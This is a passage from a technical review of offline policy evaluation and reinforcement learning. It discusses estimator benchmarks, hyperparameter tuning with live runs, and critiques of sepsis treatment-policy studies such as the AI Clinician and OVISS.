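Older benchmarks mostly compared methods across many problems. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of them. COBS, by Voloshin and colleagues, compares estimators across reinforcement-learning settings, and DOPE, by Fu and colleagues, supplies policies and datasets for testing estimators. Two benchmarks from 2026 introduce specific faults into the records, such as unknown action probabilities or unrecorded reasons for an action, and measure how much these faults worsen the estimates.

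### Treating the top fraction of a population

A company that can afford to make a special offer to only 20% of its customers might score everyone by how much the offer should help, then make the offer to the highest scorers. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, preprint, August 2026) tested six estimators on rules of this kind, using five datasets. Each person gets only one decision, so the importance weights don't multiply over time as they do in a hospital stay. But a record counts only if the person got what the new rule would have chosen, and its weight is 1 divided by the probability of that choice when the data were collected.

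Li started from synthetic or partly synthetic data and three randomised trials, then generated or selected records to imitate a chosen behaviour policy. None of the records came from a behaviour policy that someone had really used, which makes the benchmark less realistic. But Li knows every action probability and can change the behaviour policy while keeping the people and the new rule the same. Li also kept every probability at 2% or higher, so no weight exceeds 50.

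The true values are known exactly for two of the datasets. On these, the typical error was about 3% of the true value for direct prediction (which uses a model of outcomes without weights) and for doubly robust estimation, 4.2% for weighted importance sampling, and 5.7% for ordinary importance sampling. The other two estimators were hybrids that mostly gave the same results as doubly robust estimation or importance sampling, because the weights were already capped.

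The three trials are less informative because their "true" values are themselves importance-weighted estimates. When Li computed these reference values from the same people the estimators used, a weighted or doubly robust method came first on all three trials. When Li computed them from separate people, direct prediction came first on all three, and every method's error rose by 48% to 114%. A method can rank higher on a benchmark simply because it shares random errors with the reference values.

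Importance sampling did worse the more the new rule differed from the behaviour policy. Li counted a case as a failure if the estimate was typically off by more than 10%. In the setting where the behaviour policy varied its choices least, importance sampling failed in 8% of cases when that policy used the new rule's scores, 13% when it used a rival rule's scores and 32% when it used unrelated scores. Across the same three conditions, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the records to 42% and then 19%.

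Not knowing the action probabilities was a bigger problem. Importance sampling failed in 6.3% of cases overall with exact probabilities, but in 37% to 63% when Li estimated them from the data, depending on the model used. The insulin analyst would also have to estimate them. Li's behaviour policies were unusually hard to estimate, though, and a hospital with a simple written rule might do much better.

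Doubly robust estimation's median error stayed at about 4% because its outcome model compensated for the bad probabilities. When Li weakened the outcome model instead, direct prediction's error on the synthetic data rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, while the doubly robust error rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. These experiments degraded one input at a time, but an analyst with hospital records may well have both a poor outcome model and poor probabilities.

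### What effective sample size can warn about

Li also tested whether an analyst could predict when importance sampling would fail. Between a case that failed and one that didn't, the failed case had the lower effective sample size 85% of the time. Effective sample size predicted failure almost as well on problems that Li had not used to develop the warning rule. On those problems, the rule flagged 21% of cases, and 52% of the flagged cases failed, compared with 7% of the others.

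Those comparisons are between different logs, which are sets of records collected under different behaviour policies. The hospital has only one log and wants to know which of several estimates to trust, so Li ranked 12 combinations of rule and budget within each of 450 logs. The median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11, where −1 would mean that a larger effective sample size always went with a smaller error, and 0 would mean no relationship. In 42% of logs, the correlation wasn't negative.

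The reason is that effective sample size measures only how badly the records match the new policy. This mismatch varies a lot between logs, so it accounts for much of the difference in error between them. Within one log, the candidates often match the records about equally well, and the differences in error probably come mostly from noise in the outcomes. The correlation was −0.30 in logs where the match varied between candidates, but zero where it hardly varied. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to look for better data or use another estimator, but it is not a reliable way to tell which of two similar policies has the more accurate estimate.

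Effective sample size also depends on good action probabilities to be a useful warning. When Li assumed the same probability of treatment for everyone, errors were larger where effective sample size was higher. The median error was 3.7% in the quarter of cases with the lowest effective sample size and 34.9% in the quarter with the highest. Equal probabilities give every matching record the same weight, so effective sample size depends only on how many records match. In Li's data, the most records matched in the cases where the true probabilities were most extreme.

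### Rules tested on the data that produced them

Most of Li's tests use rules learned from separate data. In another experiment, Li learned and evaluated a rule on the same records, a mistake the pass/fail test avoids by splitting the data. Doubly robust estimation then overstated the rule's value by 6% to 39% on eight problems with known values.

A common precaution is *cross-fitting*, which predicts each person's outcome with a model trained on other people. Here it increased the bias by 16% to 36%. To see how this can happen, suppose a rule selects 100 people for a treatment truly worth 10 to each of them. Each had a one-half chance of receiving the treatment, and 50 did. Those 50 were lucky, with outcomes averaging 12, which is partly why the rule chose this group.

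| | Model trained on the same people | Model trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 50 who were treated | 11.5 | 10 |
| Prediction for the 50 who weren't | 10.5 | 10 |
| Average prediction | 11 | 10 |
| Correction from the treated people's outcomes | 12 − 11.5 = 0.5 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 11.5 | 12 |

The model trained on other people is exactly right, but the correction then adds back all of the luck. The other model had fitted most of that luck as if it were a real effect, and only part of it carried over to its predictions for the people who weren't treated. A better outcome model can't fix the problem, because the rule was chosen using these outcomes.

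*Honest splitting* did help. Li learned a rule on one part of the data, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated this with the parts exchanged. This made the bias 58% to 92% smaller across the eight problems. However, it estimates how good the rules produced by the learning procedure tend to be, not the value of the one rule learned from all the data. A hospital that needs a bound on a particular dosing rule still has to hold back records to evaluate that rule.

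Seven of the eight problems also use the same people with different simulated outcomes, so the range is weak evidence about other populations. On the three randomised trials, reusing the data produced negligible optimistic bias. An analyst can't assume the same will hold for her own data, because she can't directly check for the bias without knowing the true value.

### Estimators that agree and are wrong

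JUBILEE is a simulated debt-collection business with a million loans in each run. Collectors can do nothing, send a text or an app message, call, or visit, and they can offer a discount. Some borrowers are harder to reach or find it harder to pay, but the records don't show which ones. In half the runs, these hidden factors influence whom the collectors contact, so the difficult cases get more visits. In the other half, the factors still affect who pays but not who gets a visit.

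Prado and colleagues estimated the value of several policies from the records, including one that visits every eligible borrower and offers a 27.5% discount. They then ran each policy on three new populations of a million borrowers to get its true value. Their main measure is the debt recovered within nine months minus the discount the policy first offered, in dollars per decision. The table shows the results for one of their two versions of the business, with 20 runs in each column. The first two columns use doubly robust estimation on all the records, and the third uses importance sampling on the few decisions the business had made at random.

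| | All records, contact doesn't depend on hidden factors | All records, contact depends on hidden factors | Random decisions only, contact otherwise depends on hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error for the visiting policy | −$1 | −$58 | −$5 |
| 90% intervals containing its true score | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Average width of those intervals | $72 | $59 | $186 |
| Runs in which the method picked the best policy by score | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
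| Runs in which it picked the best policy by cash received | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The true score of the visiting policy in the second column is $271, so the estimate is about a fifth too low. Comparing estimators didn't expose the error, because direct prediction, both kinds of importance sampling and doubly robust estimation usually agreed to within about $2, even when they were wrong.

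The three estimates agreed because the three methods amounted to the same calculation. Prado and colleagues sorted the loans into 36 groups by the size of the debt and how late it was. Suppose one group has 100 borrowers, of whom 20 got a visit and paid $240 on average. Direct prediction gives $240 for every borrower in the group. Importance sampling estimates the probability of a visit as 20%, so it counts each visited borrower five times and gets 20 × 5 × 240/100 = $240. Doubly robust estimation starts from $240 and adds the average prediction error among the visited borrowers, which is zero. If those 20 were the hardest cases and visiting everyone would bring in $300 per borrower, all three estimates are $60 too low.

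More flexible methods didn't solve the problem. Prado and colleagues also used *gradient boosting*, which combines many small decision trees, with 15 recorded facts about each borrower. The resulting estimates differed from each other by $18 to $29 on average, but they also disagreed in runs where hidden factors didn't influence contact. When hidden factors did influence contact, all the boosted estimates for the visiting policy were still $43 to $55 too low.

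Agreement among several estimators therefore confirms less than practitioners who rely on it think. If the estimators are built differently, agreement can help rule out a badly fitted model, but it can't rule out confounding, because they all use the same incomplete records. It is more useful to compare the estimates with evidence that isn't confounded, such as the 8% of eligible decisions that JUBILEE's business made at random. But only about 1,300 of these roughly 59,000 decisions matched any one policy, so the intervals were about three times as wide.

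Outside knowledge can also help if it is accurate. Adding the exact average outcomes under the visiting policy to the direct predictions removed almost all of the error. Adding heavily biased averages made the estimate more than $200 too high, so confident but mistaken experts could do more harm than the confounding.

An interval can also miss the true score without any confounding. A bootstrap that resampled the borrowers but kept the fitted model fixed gave intervals about $1 wide, which almost never contained the true score. Refitting the model for each resample widened the intervals to between $59 and $86, and without confounding they contained the true score in 18 or 19 of 20 runs. With confounding, even the intervals from refitted models contained the visiting policy's true score in only 2 of 20 runs.

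JUBILEE uses chosen strengths for the hidden influences, and its simulator was not fitted to any real portfolio. In a separate set of runs, the average error grew from $8 with weak influences to $121 with strong ones. The benchmark shows that estimates can agree and have narrow intervals even when the error is large, but the error in real records could fall inside or outside the $8 to $121 range.

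### Picking the best of several policies

The visiting policy scored worst of the candidates in JUBILEE, so underestimating it by $58 did not affect which policy was chosen. Wrong choices came from smaller errors in comparing the two best policies. But when Prado and colleagues counted the cash that borrowers paid, before subtracting the cost of contacting them, the visiting policy was the best in every run. Because of the same underestimate, estimates from all the records then almost never picked it if hidden factors influenced contact.

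When policies were judged by cash, the best one was identified more often using only the random decisions than using the biased estimates, but still not reliably, and the difference in money lost was too uncertain to show a real advantage. When policies were judged by score, the best one was identified less often using only the random decisions. An unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error can be worse for choosing a policy than a biased one, as long as the bias affects all the leading candidates about equally.

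Li found that picking the best candidate rule is hard even without hidden factors. With three candidates, direct prediction picked the best one about two-thirds of the time and importance sampling slightly less than 60% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. With six or seven competitive candidates, each method picked the best one only about a third of the time, compared with 15% by guessing. Importance sampling was also biased towards the candidate that was easiest to evaluate, and in the worst case picked it 2.8 times as often as it was actually the best.

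### Choosing the algorithm and its settings

Before the hospital has candidate policies to compare, the analyst has to choose an algorithm and its settings. A poor choice of settings, such as the threshold in SPIBB or the penalty in RaMDP, can make a good method useless. Researchers usually choose settings by training many policies and running each in the simulator. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers on offline learning do this without treating it as part of the method. The policies are trained only on old data, but the published score is for a policy that was selected using simulator results.

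Papers rarely report how many live runs they used for tuning, so there is no reliable total. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, typically trying 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. Every finished policy was run 100 times, so tuning one algorithm for one problem typically took 20,000 live runs. The paper recommends trying 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise, which would still take 2,500 to 5,000 runs at 100 runs per policy. In the hospital, each run would be a patient's stay, often under a policy that the analyst would later discard.

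Skipping the tuning isn't safe either. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, the choice of settings affected the result more than the random seed did. Tuning also changed which algorithm looked better. Choosing the algorithm that won elsewhere is unreliable too. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 datasets, about as many as earlier papers had used, the winner differed from the overall winner in roughly 20% to 25% of the sets. Rankings agreed less between data sources, such as humans, scripted controllers or trained programs, than between random groups of datasets of the same sizes.

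Jackson and colleagues measured how well the chosen policy performs after a given number of live runs. They trained 20 policies with each algorithm on each of nine datasets, repeatedly drew eight of the 20, and used a program to choose which of the eight to run live, one run at a time. No algorithm did well on every dataset. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment had originally been tested only on simulated locomotion. On other kinds of task, they never ranked above sixth out of ten and never beat plain imitation of the data, regardless of the number of live runs.

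A few live runs can even make the choice worse. Jackson and colleagues found what they call *distractor policies*, which are worse on average than the best policies but occasionally score higher. Suppose four candidates always score 60, and four others score 100 in one run out of five and 40 otherwise, for an average of 52. After one run of each, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the erratic policies scores 100 and looks best. A hospital that tried each dosing rule on a few patients could choose a worse rule for the same reason.

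The alternative is to choose with offline evaluation. Omi and colleagues describe an early study by Paine and colleagues, who trained 2,560 policies on ten simulated control tasks and found that fitted Q-evaluation could often rank them without further live runs. But fitted Q-evaluation has settings that need tuning too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the same is true of model-based estimates, so both ways of avoiding the exploding variance of importance sampling require tuning. Their method for choosing among value estimates gave promising results in a simulated environment.

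Another recent method, TOReL, chooses settings from the old data alone. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the settings it chose for a simulated walking robot performed better than any that a live tuning method found within the number of trials allowed. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long to hold buses at stops, uses a simpler method, ranking policies by the average value that the learner's own network gives them. This is risky because the same kind of estimate grew without limit in the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues. The study also suggests running several of the resulting policies in service and keeping the best, so its practical version still uses live trials. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for live trials explicitly by setting a fixed number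 of live steps to divide between comparing policies and training them further.

The simulated results are encouraging, but in simulations the records usually contain everything the program needs to know. With patient records, the analyst can only make the choice of training settings less dependent on luck. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, for a policy on when to give drugs that remove excess fluid. They split 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 into training and validation sets in ten different random ways, and trained a policy with every combination of settings on each training set. They scored the policies with weighted importance sampling and chose the settings that did best across the ten splits. Then they retrained on all four years and evaluated the final policy on 6,805 stays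 from 2019.

This protects against choosing settings that scored well only because of one lucky split, and it keeps the last year out of the choice. But the action probabilities are estimates, and nobody knows the true value of any of the policies, so we can't tell whether the procedure chose well. Lee and colleagues also computed three other kinds of estimate to check robustness. All of them use the same records, so even if they agreed perfectly, the doctors might have acted on something the records don't contain.

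## Studies of treatment policies on patient records

Studies based on patient records have no simulator to measure a policy's true value, so readers must judge each study by its data and assumptions. Most of the high-stakes studies concern sepsis. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, and intensive-care units record both treatments in detail. Many patients die, so a better treatment rule could save many lives.

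### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second database covering hospitals across the United States. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps with 48 variables each. With this layout, a treatment can be paired with measurements that already reflect its effect. They then clustered the steps into 750 groups of similar patients and used the groups as states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including none, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

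To learn a policy, they counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions with fewer than five records, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. They did this 500 times with different samples and clusterings. Then they kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound, which they computed with weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap on admissions not used for training. The highest of 500 bounds may be high partly by chance (the multiple-comparisons problem), but they also tested the policy on the second database, which they hadn't used to select it.

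The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%. Its median estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were on average reliably better. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

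The 84.5 is hard to believe once it is translated into deaths. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion for this kind of reward, where T is the number of steps and m is the share of patients who die:

value ≈ 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2m)

With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to 17% mortality. The recorded figure was 16.4%, so the conversion works well. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to 1.4%. Taken literally, this estimate means the policy would prevent more than nine in ten deaths by adjusting two treatments. If the heavily weighted stays were short, the implied mortality would be higher, but it can't exceed 8%. Komorowski and colleagues never claimed an effect of this size. They wrote only that even a small reduction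 in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year. Such an extreme estimate suggests that the patients weighted most heavily in it were unusual.

### How few stays carry weight

A stay gets substantial weight only if the doctors did what the policy recommends at nearly every step. To keep every weight above zero, Komorowski and colleagues had the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions, or about 0.04% each. A single departure by the doctors still divides the stay's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

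*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends the policy's recommendations as ordinary ones. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is a fair answer to the charge that the policy recommends things nobody does, but it doesn't help the estimate much, because doctors' actions still rarely match the policy's at all 14 steps. The stays that do match are probably mostly ones in which the doctors kept repeating one action, such as giving nothing to a recovering patient.

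Gottesman and colleagues examined the problem with 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's authors (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) also co-wrote this paper, so it was not an attack from outside. They split the data at random 50 times, learned a policy each time and estimated its value in several ways:

- Estimators without the weighted correction varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100.
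- A learned model of the patients gave values of about 50 to 70, compared with 30 for the doctors. With the discount used here (γ = 0.95), 50 already means that nobody dies.
- A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it inherits some of the model's optimism. With a weighted estimator that used no model, the advantage disappeared.

The policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering with 100 groups and a different random start, the new policy agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A patient's recommended treatment therefore depended largely on the clustering's random start.

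They also saw policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program recommended a treatment that doctors had hardly ever tried on them. This is extrapolation error, and any intensive-care doctor would spot it. The AI Clinician's minimum of five records guards against the worst cases, though five patients are still not many.

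### The zero-drug policy and other objections

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in early 2019. Their most damaging finding was that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, for this policy, the estimator discards every patient who received either treatment, so it evaluates the policy only on the healthiest patients. They denied that this had inflated the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than the doctors do.

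The reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a do-nothing policy. But it concedes that the method can rank an absurd policy above competent doctors because of which patients it counts. Among patients on vasopressors, those whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations may also have been healthier than others in the same state, and the reply gives no evidence against this.

Komorowski and colleagues are more convincing on some other points. Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce the results using their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, which leaves out the decision whether to start a treatment at all. They had also relied on a single, very unusual patient whose blood pressure stayed around 50 for more than ten hours. Komorowski and colleagues answer the suggestion that the reward should reflect blood pressure by citing trials in which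 better short-term readings came with worse survival. They accept that four-hour time steps are coarse.

In the reply, the researchers simulated 2.5 million stays with their model and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, for which there were plenty of records, so the match is little evidence that the model is accurate for doses the doctors seldom gave.

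Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and stress that it was far from ready to direct treatment. Some of the dispute is about a claim they didn't make, although the wording of the original abstract, "reliably higher" than human clinicians, made it easy to think they had.

### Why patients whose care matched the policy do better

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched is easier to understand than an importance-weighted estimate, and probably more persuasive to a doctor. It is also weaker evidence. Suppose a drug has no effect at all, and a rule recommends the usual dose for everyone. Doctors tend to give stable patients the usual dose and to keep changing the dose for unstable ones:

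| | Got the usual dose | Died | Got another dose | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 stable patients | 480 | 48 (10%) | 320 | 32 (10%) |
| 200 unstable patients | 20 | 10 (50%) | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| All patients | 500 | 58 (11.6%) | 500 | 122 (24.4%) |

Patients whose care matched the rule died less than half as often as other patients, but following the rule would not prevent any deaths. The death rates differed because less ill patients were more likely to receive care that matched the rule.

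The AI Clinician study also found that mortality rose the further the dose was from the recommended one, in either direction. The same mechanism can produce this pattern even if the recommended dose is not the best one. Patients who get far more vasopressor than recommended are often very ill, and those who get far less may include dying patients whose families and doctors have agreed to stop treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that the share of intensive-care deaths that follow such a withdrawal ranges from 0% to 84% across studies, and that historical records do not label whether a drug was stopped for this reason or because the patient improved.

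Komorowski and colleagues tried to deal with this by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. This is sensible, but the rule depends on whether the patient died. If a doctor stopped the drug too early and the patient died, the rule may exclude that patient too, while keeping one who survived the same decision, which can make stopping look safer than it was.

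Adjusting for severity would remove the false difference in the table, provided the records show which patients were unstable.

### OVISS

The largest recent attempt to make this adjustment concerns vasopressin, a drug that doctors may add when norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor, isn't enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS, JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals in four datasets. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy used 14 measurements to decide whether to start vasopressin.

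| In the three outside datasets | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). The difference was 15 in the small held-out California set, with an interval from −48 to 129. Separate differences for the five parts of the reward range from 25 to 35. Five numbers that large can't add up to 31, so the scores evidently use different scales, and the 31-point difference can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

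The other main result is an adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) for hours in which the doctors' action matched the rule, compared with hours in which it didn't. The adjustment weights the data to balance recorded differences such as blood pressure and organ failure. If the ratio applied to a whole stay, a mortality of 40% would fall to about 35%.

The rule called for a large change in practice, and few patients had received the care it recommended. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, and they started it in the recommended hour for 338 of them (14%). If we also count the patients for whom vasopressin was neither recommended nor given, at most about one in twelve patients in the outside data received care that followed the rule throughout.

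### What the rule was rewarded for

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care research, lists the full reward. It gave 1 point for every hour the patient was alive and subtracted 20 if the patient died. Lower lactate (a sign of poor circulation), a recovery in blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose over the next few hours each added 1 point, and an improved organ-failure score added 3.

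In the appraisal's example, a patient who recovers and moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24, and so does one who dies after 44 hours, because the penalty for death is 20 points. Discounting makes this slightly worse. With γ = 0.99 per hour, and counting only survival points and the death penalty, the patient who recovers scores about 21, the one who dies after 44 hours about 23, and one who dies after 120 hours about 64. If points stop when the record ends, a policy could raise its score by prolonging the shock.

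The Bottom Line also objects that the reward for each hour counts improvements several hours later, although Q-learning already takes future hours into account. If each hour's reward includes 3 points for an improvement within the next six hours, a single improvement can be counted six times, for a total of 18 points, nearly as much as the reward for avoiding death.

*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, makes the related criticism that small rewards recurring every hour can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. It suggests repeating the analysis with a reward in which the penalty for death always outweighs the other rewards, which seems the most useful test of all. It also argues that a discount factor close to 1 can amplify noise, and suggests trying values of 0.5 to 0.7. With hourly decisions, this would test something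 quite different from survival, because at 0.7 a death 24 hours away counts for 0.7²⁴, or about 0.02% of its full penalty.

According to The Bottom Line, the learning algorithm was a form of fitted Q-learning with no penalty for actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. The experiments on unseen actions give good reason to worry about the missing penalty, although a choice between starting one drug and waiting leaves less room for strange recommendations than a choice among 25 dose combinations.

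### How OVISS dealt with confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding more seriously than most studies of this kind. They computed an *E-value*, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both matched care and death to explain away the result. For a risk ratio below 1 whose inverse is r, the formula is

E = r + √(r(r − 1))

Because death was common in these patients, the risk ratio is approximated in the usual way by the square root of the odds ratio, √0.81 = 0.90. Then r is 1.11 and E is 1.46, which matches the reported figure. The factor would have to make matched care 1.46 times as likely and cut the risk of death by the same ratio, beyond everything already in the model. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to reach "no effect".

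Those numbers are not hard to reach. Murray and colleagues list factors missing from the model that affect both treatment and survival, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A well-run unit might give antibiotics promptly and start vasopressin early, and its patients would do better whether or not the vasopressin helped.

The researchers also ran checks that ought to find nothing, and repeated the analysis with other settings:

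| Analysis | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Different reward weights | Not statistically significant |
| Check: matching a rule that starts everyone at two hours | 1.10 (0.94–1.30) |
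| Check: whether death fell in an odd or even time block | 1.17 (0.94–1.44) |

The check with the two-hour rule is useful because it shows that matching an early rule is not always associated with lower mortality. The odd-and-even check is much weaker, because there is no reason to expect severity to affect whether a death falls in an odd or an even block. A heavily confounded study could therefore pass it easily.

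The loss of significance under different settings is a bigger problem. Zhao argues that when small changes in the reward produce a very different policy, researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than a better policy. OVISS comes close to this. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared their rule with three simpler ones, all of which did worse than the doctors. But Murray and colleagues point out that the simple rules apply too late to be relevant. One, for example, applies only when norepinephrine reaches 0.7, while guidelines mention 0.25 to 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.25 might have done as well as the learned rule.

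Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs provide only weak evidence that they reduce deaths. Murray and colleagues' summary gives a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), with low certainty. This doesn't contradict OVISS, since the intervals overlap and the trials did not test the OVISS rule. In OVISS, patients whose care matched the rule also had roughly half the odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47), whereas The Bottom Line notes that earlier trials found little improvement in kidney function. Such a large difference could mean that good timing matters a great deal, but it could equally mean that the matched patients were healthier to begin with.

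Sacha and colleagues studied 1,409 patients from two of the databases that OVISS used. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025), a commentary on that study, reports as the main finding that the time from shock to vasopressin had no significant link with mortality after adjustment for norepinephrine dose and lactate. Mortality was much higher among patients who were more ill when they started vasopressin. Those receiving 28 µg of norepinephrine per minute at that point had nearly double the odds of death of those receiving 9. The OVISS rule uses more than the time since shock, and it mostly advises treating patients who never got the drug, so both studies could be right. But early treatment would also be linked with better survival if doctors simply treated less ill patients sooner.

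### Moving a policy to another department

Sepsis treatment often begins in the emergency department, before the patient reaches intensive care. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, evaluated the AI Clinician for this earlier stage. Their co-authors included Komorowski and several of the researchers behind OVISS. They first asked whether emergency records contain enough data for such a model. As the title indicates, transferring the model to emergency care was not straightforward.

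That question matters because the AI Clinician chooses a dose by placing the patient in one of 750 groups, based on dozens of vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments. A patient who arrived an hour ago may have only a few of these. A program can fill in the gaps with typical values, but those come from people who were already in intensive care, so the new patient may be placed in the wrong group and get that group's dose.

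For the original test, Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of the 459 intensive-care units in the second database because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse. The policy's score on the 79,073 admissions therefore comes from units with good records, and it may not apply to hospitals with poorer ones.

### Better estimates from the same records

Newer methods still give conflicting results on the Boston data. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares giving intravenous fluid at every step with never giving it, using an outcome based on organ failure in which lower is better. An existing estimator gives 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. The paper's own estimator, which allows for hidden actions, gives 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that don't overlap. Both estimators use the same patients, so the difference comes from their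 assumptions. A hospital using the existing estimator would conclude that the records can't settle which policy is better, while one using the new estimator would conclude that giving fluid is clearly better.

*EHR-MPC* (2026) recommends using importance sampling together with a simulation learned from the records, on the grounds that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement does help rule out errors that only one of the methods makes, but it is much weaker evidence when both depend on the same incomplete records, as the debt-collection benchmark showed.

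The records may also contain less information about treatment than their size suggests. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) compared predictions of how sepsis patients' condition would change, made with and without information about their treatment. In preliminary results, including the treatments made no significant difference to the predictions. The paper proposes that doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the data to show what another treatment would do. If so, a larger database from the same kind of hospital would add few informative comparisons.

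### Using records to decide what to trial

Hospitals can still use patient records to avoid a pointless or dangerous trial. They can reject a policy without trying it on anyone if it withholds treatment from the sickest patients, changes completely when the analyst reruns the clustering, or is supported by only a handful of stays in which the treatment given matched its recommendations. These checks are easy to run and don't require knowing the policy's true value.

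Researchers can also use patient records to find good questions. One from OVISS is whether starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.2, instead of nearly 0.4, saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of the field, recommends treating most such results as hypotheses, not prescriptions. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. The Bottom Line's reviewer is enthusiastic about a real-world test with a human checking the decisions, but would update the learning algorithm first.

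Further analysis of the same records cannot establish that patients would live longer under the rule, but a trial could, and it would not have to be impossibly large. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,470 patients in each group, or roughly 2,900 in all. That is fewer than a third of the number whose records Kalimouttou and colleagues used to validate the rule.

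## Trials and experience with systems in use

Policies learned from patient records are rarely tried on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026, and found that only three had tested their model in a prospective human trial. The three trials had 36 patients in total, and none randomly assigned patients to the learned policy or to usual care.

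The review covers only policies learned offline. Far larger trials, with random assignment, have tested policies that keep learning during use, but on decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as which message to send to someone's phone.

### Three small trials of policies learned offline

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the trial closest to the hospital's insulin problem in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. One network learned to predict how a patient's blood sugar would respond to treatment, and a second learned a dosing policy by trying out doses on the first. The second network also learned to imitate the doctors, which kept its doses within a familiar range. The first network's predictions were off by 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L on average, more than a third of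 the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

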